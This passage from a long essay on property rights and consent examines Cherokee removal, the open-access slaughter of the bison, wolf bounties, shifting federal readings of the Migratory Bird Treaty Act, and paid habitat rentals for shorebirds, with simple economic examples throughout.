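The counts of treaties and battles are good evidence that open warfare was not the usual way of acquiring land in the early republic. They are much weaker evidence about whether Native nations sold willingly. Cherokee removal appears in them as one treaty and no battles, which makes it look like trade. They also give the same weight to a treaty over a few farms as to one over half a state.

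The army's effect is also hard to separate from the other changes of the 1840s. The United States acquired California and the Southwest, prospectors found gold, and settlers met nations with a different way of life. Even the date of the change is uncertain, since *Reason* puts the start of the standing army in the Mexican War and *The American Conservative* puts it after the Civil War. A smaller regular army existed well before either war, and Scott used part of it against the Cherokees.

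*European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) suggests other causes for the fighting between U.S. troops and Native nations from 1869 to 1890. It estimates that immigration, combined with access to a railway, raised the probability of a conflict by about 46%. The army may therefore have been drawn into conflicts that settlers caused, as well as causing some itself.

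Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*. They collected records of violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states, and used mine discoveries to identify places where settlers arrived early. They found that small groups of settlers, in counties with almost no government, drove most of the conflicts. Killings stopped when state institutions arrived. Fewer people died where the tribe was militarily strong and had a clear hierarchy.

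These findings count against the idea that settlers without an army behind them would usually negotiate. They don't directly contradict Anderson and McChesney's findings, because a battle with the army is different from a killing at a mining camp. The arrival of government doesn't necessarily protect anyone's title either. Georgia brought courts, surveyors and a police force to Cherokee country and used them to give the land to other people.

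### Payment under threat

This history can be read as fairly hopeful about property, since taking everything by force was expensive and weak parties often kept something as a result. American leaders had good reason to fear war. In King Philip's War, in the 1670s, Native forces destroyed or damaged more than half of Plymouth Colony's towns and killed one in twelve of its men. Washington argued in 1783 that the country could gain only land from a war, and could buy that land for less. By the twentieth century the United States had paid some $800 million for Native land, according to the Independent Institute. Even the Cherokees, who had lost outright in politics, received money and land in the west, and about 1,000 managed to stay in North Carolina.

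On a darker reading, the stronger side made these payments to avoid the trouble of a war, and paid less as war became easier to win. Georgia's governor said nearly this in 1830, when he described treaties as expedients for getting "savage" people to give up without bloodshed the land that, in his view, civilised people had a right to. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested the idea on treaties between Native nations and the United States and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

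Kades thinks "raid" or "trade" is a false choice, because American negotiators used both at once. In his example, peace is worth ten units to the two sides combined. A war would leave the United States with two units and the Native nation with none, while a peaceful deal might give the United States anything from three to nine. This range gave negotiators a reason to bluff, bribe chiefs and play one group off against another even when they did not intend to fight.

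Historians disagree about how much weight to give law in explaining the transfer of Native land. Banner argues that the result depended on the time, the place and the balance of power, and that neither simple consent nor simple coercion describes it. In Banner's account, whites came to write and enforce the rules for buying land as they grew stronger. The historian Eric Foner, reviewing Banner's book, puts more emphasis on force. He writes that whites wanted the land from the outset and got almost all of it, putting down resistance with "brutally effective violence". Kades quotes another historian, Richard White, who found that Native people and colonists around the Great Lakes accommodated each other for as long as neither could get its way by force. The accommodation broke down when the Native nations lost the power to insist on it.

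The first reading explains why the United States usually paid, but the second better explains how much it paid and why the Cherokees lost their land. In 1823 they could refuse to sell because they expected the federal government to honour its treaties. By 1835 a few were willing to sell, against the wishes of nearly all other Cherokees, because they no longer expected it to. The treaties had not changed, and the Cherokees had even won a case in the Supreme Court. The $5 million could be evidence that the title still had some force, since Georgia would have paid nothing. But Congress might have paid that much just to avoid a war or to ease its conscience.

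In the Treaty of New Echota, the United States gave the Cherokees a new guarantee that their western land would never become part of any state or territory without their consent. Around 1900 Congress forced the Cherokees to divide their common land into individual plots. In 1905 voters in the Cherokee Nation and neighbouring Native nations asked for a state of their own, but Congress refused, and in 1907 the land became part of Oklahoma.

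## The American bison: animals without an owner

Nobody owned the bison, so hunters could kill them without anyone's consent, whereas the United States needed a treaty to get the Cherokees' land, even if it settled for one that their government had never approved. North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century, according to the estimates that Taylor (2011) considers most reliable in *Buffalo Hunt*. Settlers took more than a century to remove them from the country east of the Mississippi. The 10 to 15 million that remained on the Great Plains were nearly gone little more than ten years after hunters began killing them for leather. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained there.

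### The rule of capture

Under American law, a wild animal belonged to nobody until someone killed or captured it. Lawyers call this the *rule of capture* and usually teach it through a New York case, *Pierson v. Post* (1805). Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across an empty beach when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and lost. The court held that chasing the fox did not make it his, and that he would have had to kill it, trap it or wound it so badly that it could not get away.

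The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it gave hunters no reason to leave an animal alone. A hunter who spared a bison one year had no better claim to it the next year than anyone else. To own it alive, he had to catch it and keep it enclosed, and bison are large and bad-tempered and need a lot of grazing land. The economist Dean Lueck, whose work Taylor discusses, concluded that this made them too costly to domesticate.

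The bison had no property rights, no money, and no owner who might have defended them as property. Anyone who wanted to save them would have had to pay the hunters to stop, and there was no obvious way to do that.

### Why each hunter shoots

A resource is under *open access* if anyone may take from it and nobody may exclude others. Suppose ten crews hunt the same range, and a bison cow's hide is worth $3 after expenses. If every crew leaves the cow alone for a year, she will have a calf, and the two animals together will be worth $5. A single owner of the range would wait. But a crew that waits has only a one in ten chance of getting the two animals next year. Waiting is therefore worth only 50 cents to that crew, so it shoots the cow now for $3.

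In general, a crew shoots whenever

*h > v / n*

where *h* is what the hide earns today, *v* is what the animal and its young will be worth next year, and *n* is the number of crews with an equal chance of getting them. With these prices even two crews are too many, because half of $5 is less than $3.

The crews might agree to hold back. If there are ten cows and all ten crews wait, each can expect $5 next year. But a crew that secretly shoots one cow gets $3 at once and can still expect a tenth of the remaining $45, for a total of $7.50. Even if all ten crews keep their word, an eleventh can come and shoot all the cows.

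A rich protector would face the same difficulty. He could pay one crew more than $3 to spare the cow, but the next crew would shoot her unless he paid it too. American Electric Power could buy out most of Cheshire because the village had a limited number of owners, whereas open access puts no limit on the number of people a protector might have to pay.

### The hide boom

Before 1870 most dead bison were not worth much. A hunter could sell the meat only if he got it to market before it rotted, and the thick winter coats, known as robes, came only from animals killed in the coldest months. In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather tough enough for army boots and the belts that drove factory machinery.

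In May 1871, other hunters at Fort Wallace told George "Hodoo" Brown, a meat hunter in Kansas, to take the hides and leave the meat. "What the devil would I do with the hides?" he asked. They gave him the name of a dealer in Leavenworth, and on his next trip he went skinning.

On Taylor's figures, a crew of one shooter, two skinners and a cook could take 60 bison a day and earn about $4,500 in a month. The same four men might have made $200 between them in ordinary jobs. They had to pay for ammunition and wagons, but the difference in earnings helps explain why so many people joined in. Hunters had finished off the southern herd by 1879 and the northern one by about 1883.

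Nobody kept proper records of how many bison were killed. Colonel Richard Dodge, an army officer, estimated the number by asking three railroads how many hides they had shipped. Only one answered, so he multiplied its figures by three. To allow for waste, he assumed that five bison had died for every hide shipped in 1871, falling to one and a quarter by 1874.

Taylor used trade statistics instead. American export records did not separate bison hides from cattle hides, so he had to estimate how many were bison. He assumed that all the hides exported in 1870 and 1886 came from cattle, since the bison trade had not started in the first year and was over by the second. Exports in those years were 1% and 1.7% of the hides from slaughtered cattle. He drew a straight line between the two percentages and treated all exports above it as bison. This gave him almost six million bison hides exported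 from 1871 to 1883, and a kill of nearly nine million. The estimate falls close to zero in 1880, after the southern hunt had ended and before the northern one had really begun, as we would expect if the exports above the line were bison hides.

The weakness of this method is that any other surge in exports of cattle hides would look like bison hides. Taylor therefore ran a second test using the import records of Britain and France, which had tanners who could use bison hides, and Canada, which apparently did not. During the southern hunt, the American share of raw hide imports into Britain and France rose by almost five percentage points, from close to zero, with no similar jump in Canada. Canada is an imperfect comparison, as Taylor admits, and it already got over 90% of its imported hides from the United States, so the share had little room to rise. But the two methods agree fairly well,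 and both put the peak at over a million hides in 1875.

The hunters could have gone on selling hides for much longer. Taylor uses a standard formula for how a herd grows:

*growth per year = 0.2 × S × (1 − S/15)*

Here *S* is the size of the herd in millions, and 15 million is the most the plains could feed. Growth is fastest in the middle, because a small herd has few mothers and a herd near the limit runs short of grass. A herd of 7.5 million grows by 750,000 a year, so hunters could take that many each year without shrinking it. Exports averaged about 460,000 hides a year. Without waste, the herd might have supplied the whole European trade indefinitely and left almost 300,000 animals a year for everybody else. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that the slaughter was a poor way to make money from bison.

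Leather buyers could use cattle hides instead of bison hides, and even in 1875 bison made up only 3% or 4% of world hide exports. The price of bison hides therefore did not fall during the glut, which would have led hunters to quit, or rise during the later shortage, which would have alerted the government.

### The army, the railroads and Native hunters

Taylor found no evidence of a secret order to exterminate the herds, though many accounts blame the slaughter on the army, which was fighting the Plains nations and knew that they lived on bison. The stories of soldiers shooting bison involve tens or hundreds of animals at a time, while the total killed was in the millions.

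He thinks the case against the government for standing by is much stronger. In 1873 Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo". The following year Congress passed a bill that would have let only Native hunters kill female bison on federal land, but President Grant didn't sign it and it never became law.

The railroads carried hides, but the Union Pacific had reached Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 1867, several years before the boom. In the late 1870s, less than a quarter of the hides delivered to the New York market came by rail.

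Native overhunting is harder to rule out. Native and Métis hunters (the Métis are a people of mixed Native and European descent) had wiped out Canada's smaller herd by 1879, before American hide hunters got there. They hunted for food, for robes and for pemmican, a mixture of dried meat, fat and berries that kept for years, which they supplied to the Hudson's Bay Company. This suggests that open access could destroy a herd without the new leather, given more time. It doesn't undermine Taylor's explanation of the American slaughter, which was much faster.

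### When property rights appear

If owning bison would have saved them and made somebody rich, why did nobody become their owner? In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), the best-known theory of when ownership develops, the economist Harold Demsetz argued that people create property rights when the gains come to exceed the costs. The gains come from dealing with externalities. For example, a hunter who takes a beaver leaves fewer for everyone else, and he has no reason to care about that until somebody owns the beavers.

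Demsetz's main example was the Native hunters of the Labrador Peninsula. According to the economics website Econlib, the anthropologist Frank Speck had found that they had a long tradition of owning land, and in 1954 Eleanor Leacock linked this to the commercial fur trade. Private hunting territories were oldest and most complete around the early trading centres, according to a passage of Demsetz's article quoted by Essential Scholars (2023).

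Suppose marking out a territory and keeping others off it costs a family the equivalent of $20 a year. If people want beavers only for their own food and clothing, protecting the animals might be worth $5 a year, so the family won't do it. Once European traders are buying pelts, protecting them might be worth $50 a year, which more than covers the cost.

Demsetz gave two reasons why the peoples of the southwestern plains had no such territories. First, before Europeans brought cattle, the plains had no animals as valuable in trade as the forest's fur-bearers. Second, plains animals graze over wide areas, whereas forest animals stay put. A family that spares a beaver can expect to find it in the same place next winter, but if it spares a bison, its neighbours may kill the animal instead.

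The first reason stopped being true in 1871, when bison hides suddenly had a world market. The theory predicts at least some movement towards ownership after that, but there was very little until the herds had almost gone. Lueck explains this by the cost of owning bison. Taylor puts more weight on the gains, because a hide never fetched more than about $3, which gave people little reason to conserve the herds. These explanations seem compatible. Demsetz's theory also leaves out how quickly hunters and institutions respond. Hunters can change what they do in a week, while legislatures and courts may need years, and the southern herd lasted only about eight years.

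There is also some doubt that the plains lacked property rights. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones 2023) reports that anthropologists have more recently argued that bison-hunting societies had well-defined systems for owning hunting grounds. Those societies also encouraged the short grasses that bison prefer. Lueck suggests that pressure from settlers and the army broke down the Native nations' shared management of the herds. If so, the United States helped create the open access.

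The federal government could have limited the bison hunt without private ownership. It capped the fur seal kill on Alaska's Pribilof Islands at 100,000 a year. Enforcing a similar cap across the Great Plains would have been nearly impossible, but almost all the bison hides left through a handful of ports, where officials could have taxed them. Since American sellers could not raise the world price, the tax would have come out of the hunters' earnings. At $2 a hide, many of them would have quit hunting bison.

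### Hunters, farmers and wolf bounties

The hide hunters killed bison for their skins, so this is a case of taking rather than incidental harm.

Farming harmed bison incidentally, as it had harmed the deer and other game that eastern Native nations hunted. Taylor attributes the disappearance of bison east of the Mississippi to habitat loss and hunting for food. On the Great Plains, farming had little effect on bison before the slaughter, since farms covered less than 1% of the land in 1860. Ploughing would presumably have reduced the western herds eventually, but hide hunters slaughtered them first.

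Wolves were killed for a different reason than bison. From colonial times until the middle of the twentieth century, American governments paid bounties on wolves, mountain lions and other predators. Whiteley (2023), in *Property in Wolves*, argues that legislators wanted the wolves gone because they ate livestock, and that the killing was not a by-product of westward expansion. In this kind of deliberate clearance, the dead animal has no value in itself and the government pays to be rid of it. Clearance can fail, as it did with coyotes, which survived the bounties and may even have spread.

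Whiteley calls the bounties a "double subsidy" to livestock. They made cattle and sheep cheaper to raise and land less valuable to anyone who wanted to use it in a wilder state.

Government payments for killing wolves also complicate the use of Demsetz's theory to defend private land. A wolf pack threatens every herd in a district, which gives neighbours a reason to hold land together and share the cost of guarding it. The payments removed that reason. Defenders of private land argue that communities chose private ownership because it worked best. Whiteley claims that Americans' choice of private property is weaker evidence of its efficiency if the state was supporting it, but does not claim that they would otherwise have held their land in common.

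### The nations that lived on bison

The hide hunters also harmed the many Plains nations that relied on bison for food, clothing, shelter and tools. The hunters wanted nothing from these nations, and the hunger they caused was incidental to their trade. Some army officers, however, wanted Native people to go hungry, because they believed that they would not settle on reservations while they could still hunt.

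In treaties of the late 1860s, several of these nations gave up large areas of land in exchange for payments, public services and the exclusive right to hunt the herds. In effect, they had already paid for the bison with land. Delano then refused to stop hide hunters from entering Sioux territory. As with the Cherokees, the treaty right was worth little because the government would not enforce it.

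Feir and colleagues tried to measure how the loss affected people. They compared 106 nations that had never relied on bison with 23 that had relied on bison for food and whose homelands overlapped with the herds' range in 1870. The Mandan lived among the herds but mainly farmed, so the study did not count them as reliant.

Evidence of the immediate effects comes from the heights of nearly 9,000 people, which the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team measured around the 1890s. Children who go hungry tend to grow up shorter, so height is a rough record of how well people ate. Among those born before the slaughter, men from the bison nations averaged 171.3 cm and other Native men 168.6 cm. The difference among women in the two groups was similar.

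The researchers measured how much heights changed between people born before and after 1886, by which time the last stored bison meat would have run out, and compared the change in the bison nations with the change in the other nations. Simply comparing younger and older people would have mixed the effect of losing the bison with the effects of everything else that was happening to Native Americans. Heights in the bison nations fell by up to 2.9 cm relative to the others, which eliminated nearly all of their height advantage.

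This result holds only if the two groups' heights would have followed the same trend had the bison survived. Heights before the slaughter give some support for that. Boas did not choose his subjects at random. The smallest and weakest children may also have died before he could measure them, in which case the true effect was probably larger.

The 1900 census suggests that many did die. Among mothers born after the slaughter began, the share of children who survived was about 16 percentage points lower in the bison nations. Men in those nations were also 19 points less likely to report an occupation. These comparisons allow for differences in geography, culture and contact with settlers, but they include no data from before the slaughter, so they are weaker evidence than the height data.

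Between 1945 and 2019, income per person was still about 25% lower on the bison nations' reservations than on the others, a difference of about $3,100 a year in 2010 prices. Soil quality, the Dust Bowl and later federal land policy explain almost none of this gap. When Feir and colleagues control for factors such as when railways arrived and when each nation lost its land, the gap shrinks to about 17% and the estimate becomes less certain.

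People did not recover in 150 years, partly because they could hardly move at first. Native Americans generally needed an official's permission to leave a reservation, and the federal government pushed them into farming. Some communities got by for a while by gathering bison bones from the plains and selling them for fertiliser. Feir and colleagues think lack of credit caused much of the lasting damage. By 1930, men from bison nations that had been farther from a bank in 1870 were more likely to work in agriculture and less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction. The evidence that banks affected later incomes is weaker, because the estimated effect falls by nearly a third and is no longer statistically significant once the researchers also account for how densely settled each area was.

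A hide hunter who considered only his own costs would have ignored all of this. Even a single owner of all the herds, with good reason to preserve them, might have sold the hides to Europe and left the Plains nations hungry if he had not needed their permission.

### Herds behind fences

A few ranchers caught bison while some remained in the wild. Charles Goodnight, a Texas cattleman, took several from what was left of the southern herd. Almost all of today's bison descend from five herds, including his. Taylor thinks private herds like these probably saved the species before federal protection arrived in the 1890s.

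The rule of capture helped the ranchers. A man who caught a live bison and fenced it in owned it, just as a hunter owned a hide, and his neighbours could not legally shoot it. Fencing a few dozen animals was much easier than fencing millions. Ordinary hides stayed cheap, but the price of robes and mounted heads rose as bison became rare, which gave ranchers more reason to keep some bison.

Cattle had owners, and their numbers in the United States grew from about 25 million in 1867 to more than 55 million by the late 1880s. The herds kept growing even though Americans slaughtered around 10 million cattle in 1875 alone, more than the hide hunters' total kill of bison. Ownership was not the only reason for this growth, since cattle were also spreading onto land that the bison had left. But owners had a reason to preserve their herds, because a rancher who killed every cow one year would have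 had nothing to sell the next. For an individual cow, ownership only delayed slaughter until the rancher could get a good price.

Secure ownership may not save the herd, because it leaves the owner free to kill it. Suppose a rancher owns 100 bison worth $3 each, and money in the bank earns 8% a year. If the herd grows by 20% a year, he can sell 20 animals annually for $60 and keep the rest, which is more than the $24 a year he would earn by killing them all and banking the $300. If it grows by only 5%, the living herd earns him $15 a year, and he does better to kill it. He would also do better to replace the faster-growing herd if cattle on the same grass would earn him $100 a year.

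A living wolf was worth less than nothing to most ranchers, so if they had owned the local wolves, they would have killed them anyway and only saved the government the bounty. Ownership doesn't help such animals unless somebody pays to keep them alive, holds land for them or gets a law passed to protect them, as later happened with migratory birds. Some bounty laws did give cheats a financial interest in live wolves, and legislators worried that they would keep a breeding population going to claim the reward every year.

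## Migratory birds: incidental killing and people who pay to prevent it

In the late nineteenth century, hunters sold wild birds commercially, as they did bison hides. Restaurants bought the birds for food, and hat-makers bought the feathers. The London market once used the feathers of nearly 130,000 egrets in nine months. Congress responded with the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which implemented a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada. The Act makes it a crime to hunt, take, capture or kill a migratory bird without permission. It covers 1,093 species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act (MBTA)*.

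The feather trade has ended, but people still kill huge numbers of birds, mostly unintentionally. Nobody benefits when a duck lands in an oil pit or a warbler flies into an office window.

### How many birds die

| Cause | Estimated bird deaths a year in the United States |
|---|---|
| Cats | 1.3 to 4 billion |
| Collisions with buildings, mainly glass | 365 to 988 million |
| Collisions with vehicles | 89 to 340 million |
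| Collisions with power lines | 8 to 57 million |
| Communication towers | about 6.6 million |
| Electrocution on power lines | 0.9 to 11.6 million |
| Oil pits | 0.5 to 1 million |
| Wind turbines | 140,000 to 328,000 |

Most of these figures come from work that Loss, Will and Marra (2015) reviewed in *Direct Mortality of Birds from Anthropogenic Causes*. Researchers search for dead birds at a sample of sites, adjust the count for birds that scavengers removed or searchers missed, and scale the result up to the whole country. The ranges are wide because few of the local studies used random samples.

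Some of the estimates are probably too low. The wind figure dates from around 2012, and the country's wind capacity has more than doubled since. Kornreich and colleagues (2024) found that about 60% of the birds brought to wildlife rehabilitators after hitting buildings died. Surveys that count only the bodies under a window miss birds that fly off and die elsewhere, so the researchers think buildings may kill more than a billion birds a year.

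The table leaves out birds that die because a farm or suburb has replaced their habitat. It also gives little indication of which deaths threaten a species. Losing a few eagles, which breed slowly, may matter more than losing thousands of sparrows.

### Does the Act cover accidents?

The Department of the Interior's *The Migratory Bird Treaty Act Does Not Prohibit Incidental Take* (2017) defines *incidental take* as take that results from an activity but is not its purpose. From the early 1970s until 2017, the department treated it as a crime. A company could be fined up to $15,000, and an individual jailed for up to six months, even if nobody had meant to hurt a bird.

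In practice, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the agency within the department that enforces the Act, seldom asked for a prosecution. It usually warned companies about hazards and suggested remedies, and it went to prosecutors when a company ignored repeated warnings or killed a great many birds. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, says the threat of prosecution was enough to make companies take cheap precautions, such as putting nets over oil pits and flashing lights on towers.

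Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the Act covered incidental killing. In 1978 one upheld a company's conviction for bird deaths in a pond of toxic waste water. In 2010 another held that an oil company was liable if it could foresee that birds would die in its equipment. But in 2015 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned the conviction of the oil company CITGO, whose uncovered tanks had killed birds. The court held that only a deliberate act aimed at birds could be a "taking".

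In December 2017 the Interior Department's top lawyer adopted a similar view for the whole country. He pointed out that Congress had passed the Act to stop commercial hunting, and argued that the older reading hung a "sword of Damocles" over ordinary business, because a company could face a penalty for every bird it killed by accident.

The Fish and Wildlife Service then gave its staff examples. In one, the owner of a barn with nesting owls could knock it down and kill the chicks, even if he knew they would die, as long as killing them was not his purpose.

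Conservation groups and eight states sued. Judge Caproni (2020), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Department of the Interior*, ruled for them and threw out the opinion. The Act prohibits killing birds "by any means or in any manner", and she found nothing in those words that limited it to actions aimed at birds. If Congress had cared only about hunting, it would have had little need for the word "kill", since "hunt" and "take" would cover almost everything.

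The government warned that Caproni's reading of the Act could criminalize anyone who let a cat out. She replied that the Act had applied to accidents for decades without this happening. A court can also require that the death be a direct and foreseeable result of what the defendant did.

Her reading fits the words of the Act better, but companies have a reasonable complaint. A utility can't run thousands of miles of power lines without killing some birds, and the National Law Review notes that it can't get a permit for incidental deaths. It has to trust prosecutors not to charge it. A permit system would largely solve this, and the Biden administration drafted one but withdrew it in 2023.

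Neither reading does much about the biggest causes of bird deaths. Cats and windows kill far more birds than oil pits do, but they belong to millions of households, and the government has never tried to prosecute all those households.

### Reversals since 2017

Congress has not substantially changed the Act's main prohibition since 1936. But the government has repeatedly changed its position on accidental deaths, as a timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Migratory Bird Treaty Act* (2025) shows.

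| Date | What happened | Did the Act then cover incidental killing? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The outgoing Obama administration issued a legal opinion | Yes |
| December 2017 | The Trump administration replaced it | No |
| August 2020 | Judge Caproni struck down the replacement | Yes |
| January 2021 | The Trump administration issued a formal rule, which took effect in March | No |
| October 2021 | The Biden administration revoked the rule, with effect from December | Yes |
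| April 2025 | The second Trump administration restored the December 2017 opinion | No, with one exception |

The exception is the federal court district where Judge Caproni sits, which includes Manhattan but not Brooklyn. The Department of the Interior's one-page *Withdrawal of Solicitor Opinion M-37065* (2025), which made this change, cites the president's order on "Unleashing American Energy" and objects that no appeals court reviewed the 2020 ruling. It does not address her reading of the Act. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Incidental Take* (2026), a May presentation, gives the restored opinion as the government's position.

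In September 2026 the government extended the same approach to the Endangered Species Act, which protects animals and plants at risk of extinction. According to the National Law Review's *Repeal of the “Harm” Definition and New Service Memos* (2026), officials told their staff that "take" under that Act means only activities purposefully directed at particular animals. Experts told Brown (2026), in *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species*, that a timber company could now log a forest in the Pacific Northwest even if it knew this might kill endangered birds in the trees.

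This reading may not survive in court. In 1995 a majority of the Supreme Court rejected a similar reading of the Endangered Species Act. That reading would have let a developer drain a pond knowing it would kill endangered turtles, as long as he wasn't draining it to catch or kill them.

### What changed for companies

BP paid $100 million for the bird deaths caused by the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Bloomberg Government's *Advocates See Trump’s Move to Kill Wind as Legally Vulnerable*. Government scientists later estimated that the spill killed between about 56,000 and 102,000 birds, so the penalty was roughly $1,000 to $1,800 a bird.

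By the 2017 opinion's reading, BP would have owed nothing under the Act, because it did not spill the oil to kill birds. BP would still have been liable under other laws, including one that makes polluters pay for damage to wildlife and its habitat. The spill cost BP more than $60 billion, so the penalty for the birds can't have been its main reason to avoid another spill. After the Fifth Circuit's 2015 ruling, prosecutors might find it hard to win a similar case in Louisiana under any administration.

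The threat of a penalty probably matters more for small hazards that are cheap to fix. Suppose a net over an oil pit costs $1,000 a year, and a company that leaves the pit open has a 10% chance each year of a $15,000 fine. The expected fine is $1,500, so the company buys the net. If the chance falls to 2%, the expected fine is $300, so the company no longer has a financial reason to buy the net and leaves the pit open.

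The chance of prosecution may not fall to zero. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, so a company could face charges under the next president for birds that die under this one. It would have a good defence, though, if it had relied on the government's reading of the law.

The 2017 opinion appears to have weakened enforcement. Caproni found that it had removed much of companies' incentive to take precautions. She also noted that the Fish and Wildlife Service had declined to investigate an oil spill in Massachusetts that killed 29 birds, because their deaths were incidental. But we can't tell from this how many more birds died. Some companies may have kept their nets because they had already paid for them, or because they expected the policy to change again.

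### Whose right is it?

The Act can look like a right that birds hold against people. But the treaty behind it set out to save birds that are "either useful to man or are harmless", and it allows people to kill birds that seriously damage crops. American courts often describe the state as a trustee of wildlife, as Goble and Freyfogle (2003), in *Wildlife Law*, explain. The beneficiaries of this trust are the people of the state, rather than the animals. (Under the rule of capture, a hunter can still become the owner of a wild bird by lawfully killing it.)

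If people hold the right, they can also give it up. In April 2025 an official withdrew the birds' protection from accidental killing in a one-page memo, although the birds' situation had not changed since March. When the United States stopped honouring Cherokee title, the Cherokees could at least petition the Senate, whereas birds depend on somebody else to object.

People can also revive the claim for reasons that have little to do with birds. In July 2025, less than four months after restoring the 2017 opinion, the Interior Department said it would review whether bird deaths at wind farms count as "incidental" takings. Public Domain's *The Trump Team's Incoherence On Migratory Bird Rules* points out that the administration had just said such deaths were legal. President Trump's strong dislike of wind power seems a likelier reason for the review than a new concern for birds.

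However, no single official can give up the whole claim. It's still a crime to shoot a protected bird without permission, and only Congress can change that. The groups and states that sued in 2018 also got the older reading of the law restored for a time. They could sue because they had interests of their own in the birds, and the judge did not have to decide whether birds have interests.

Bird lovers were in a weaker legal position than xAI's neighbours in Southaven. The Clean Air Act lets residents sue a polluter directly when regulators do nothing, but the Migratory Bird Treaty Act has no such provision. Bird lovers can challenge the government's policy, but they can't sue an oil company for leaving its pits open. The Endangered Species Act does allow such suits, so conservation groups may be able to sue companies directly for killing endangered species, however the government now interprets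 "take".

### Renting a wetland for a few weeks

Even the broad reading of the Migratory Bird Treaty Act does not protect habitat. Two appeals courts have held that logging a forest where birds live is not a "taking", although some birds will die as a result. Congress dealt with habitat separately in 1929, when it authorised the government to buy or rent land for bird sanctuaries. Private groups also buy or rent land for this purpose.

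California's Central Valley has lost more than 90% of its wetlands, mostly to farming. Millions of ducks, geese and shorebirds still pass through or spend the winter there, and many use flooded rice fields in place of the lost wetlands. Farmers flood the fields after the harvest to rot the straw, and usually drain them in late winter to prepare for planting, before some shorebirds have arrived.

In 2014 The Nature Conservancy, a charity, began paying farmers to keep fields wet for longer, in a programme called BirdReturns. Its scientists combined birdwatchers' sightings with satellite images of surface water to predict where and when shorebirds would be short of habitat. The charity then asked farmers in those areas how much they would charge to keep a few inches of water on a field for a set number of weeks. It chose among the bids by comparing price with habitat quality.

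This is a *reverse auction*, in which sellers compete by asking for less. A farmer knows what the extra water and the delay will cost him, but the charity doesn't. If he asks for much more than his costs, he may lose the contract to a neighbour.

The lowest bid per acre may not be the best. Suppose one farmer wants $30 an acre for a field expected to attract 10 birds an acre, and another wants $50 an acre for a field expected to attract 25. The first field costs $3 a bird and the second only $2, so the charity should take the second.

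The first auction added about 10,000 acres of temporary wetland in early 2014. *Dynamic Conservation for Migratory Species* (Reynolds and colleagues, 2017) reports that surveyors found far more shorebirds, of more species, on fields in the programme than on comparable fields outside it. The birds used the water, but some might have found food elsewhere without it, so the surveys don't show how many extra birds survived.

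Reynolds and colleagues argue that renting habitat is a cost-effective way to help birds that need it for only part of the year. Suppose an acre of rice land costs $12,000 and a charity could otherwise earn 4% a year on its money. Owning the acre would cost the charity $480 a year in lost income, while renting it for a few weeks might cost $50. The charity could recover much of the $480 by leasing the land to a rice grower for the rest of the year, but it would still need $12,000 at the start.

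Buying has other advantages over renting. Anderson (2004), in *Viewing Land Conservation through Coase-Colored Glasses*, explains that anyone who rents land has to agree terms with the owner and check that he keeps to them. For a flooded field, these would include the depth of the water and the dates, which a charity that owned the field could decide for itself. Owning also protects the charity if land or water becomes more expensive. Birds need help most in a drought, but farmers will then want more money for using scarce water on them, so a charity with a fixed budget will be able to rent fewer acres.

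### Who pays, and for which birds

BirdReturns and the Migratory Bird Treaty Act rest on opposite assumptions about who holds the right. Under the Act, a company that has to put a net over its oil pit pays for the net itself, but a rice farmer may drain his field whenever he likes, so anyone who wants him to wait has to pay him. In *Donning Coase-coloured glasses*, Anderson (2004) objects to calling something like a cleared hillside an externality, because this assumes that passers-by have a right to look at trees. If they have no such right, they must buy the view or do without it.

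Birdwatchers would find it difficult to buy habitat together. Suppose it costs $50 to keep an acre wet, and each of 10,000 birdwatchers would get one cent's worth of pleasure from the birds on it. The acre is worth $100 to them in total, but none would spend $50 to gain a cent. Each would rather enjoy the birds while the others pay, which economists call *free riding*.

A landowner can avoid this problem if people have to come through a gate to enjoy what he provides. Anderson's example is a ski club in Bozeman, Montana, that grooms trails in a public park and sells buttons to the skiers. Those wearing a button remind the others to buy one. But nobody can collect money from everyone who might see a sandpiper between Alaska and Mexico, or who is just glad that sandpipers exist.

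People do give to conservation despite this. Anderson reports that the number of American land trusts, which buy land or pay its owners to limit how they use it, grew from 52 in 1950 to more than 1,200 in 2000. By then they controlled over six million acres. But he points out that many trusts get government money or depend on tax-deductible gifts, so taxpayers who never chose to contribute cover part of the cost. The federal government deals with free riding more directly for duck hunters, who have had to buy a special stamp every year since 1934. The money goes mainly towards wetlands.

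The duck stamp also shows that payments follow the payers' tastes. Wetlands that the government buys for ducks help many other species, but hunters' money is unlikely to save a bird of dry grassland that nobody hunts. BirdReturns depends on donors who like shorebirds, and on sightings from birdwatchers who choose where to go. An animal that people find dull or ugly may get no habitat, even if it needs it just as badly. Even a popular species can lose its habitat if donors lose interest, or if the farmer finds a more profitable use for his land and charges more to cooperate.

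Defenders of these payments can reply that the law does even less for birds. An American court might order a company to cover an oil pit, at least under some administrations, but no court would order a rice farmer to keep his field flooded in March for sandpipers. The Nature Conservancy got thousands of acres flooded by paying farmers, and it didn't have to wait for judges and officials to agree on what counts as killing a bird.

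## Animals and rivers as owners

If sandpipers had owned the Central Valley's rice fields, a farmer would have needed their permission to drain one in March, and no charity would have had to pay him to wait. Sandpipers can't give permission, so somebody would have to act for them. Proposals to let animals or rivers own property therefore depend heavily on who represents the owner and what that representative may do.

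### Guardians for forests and habitats

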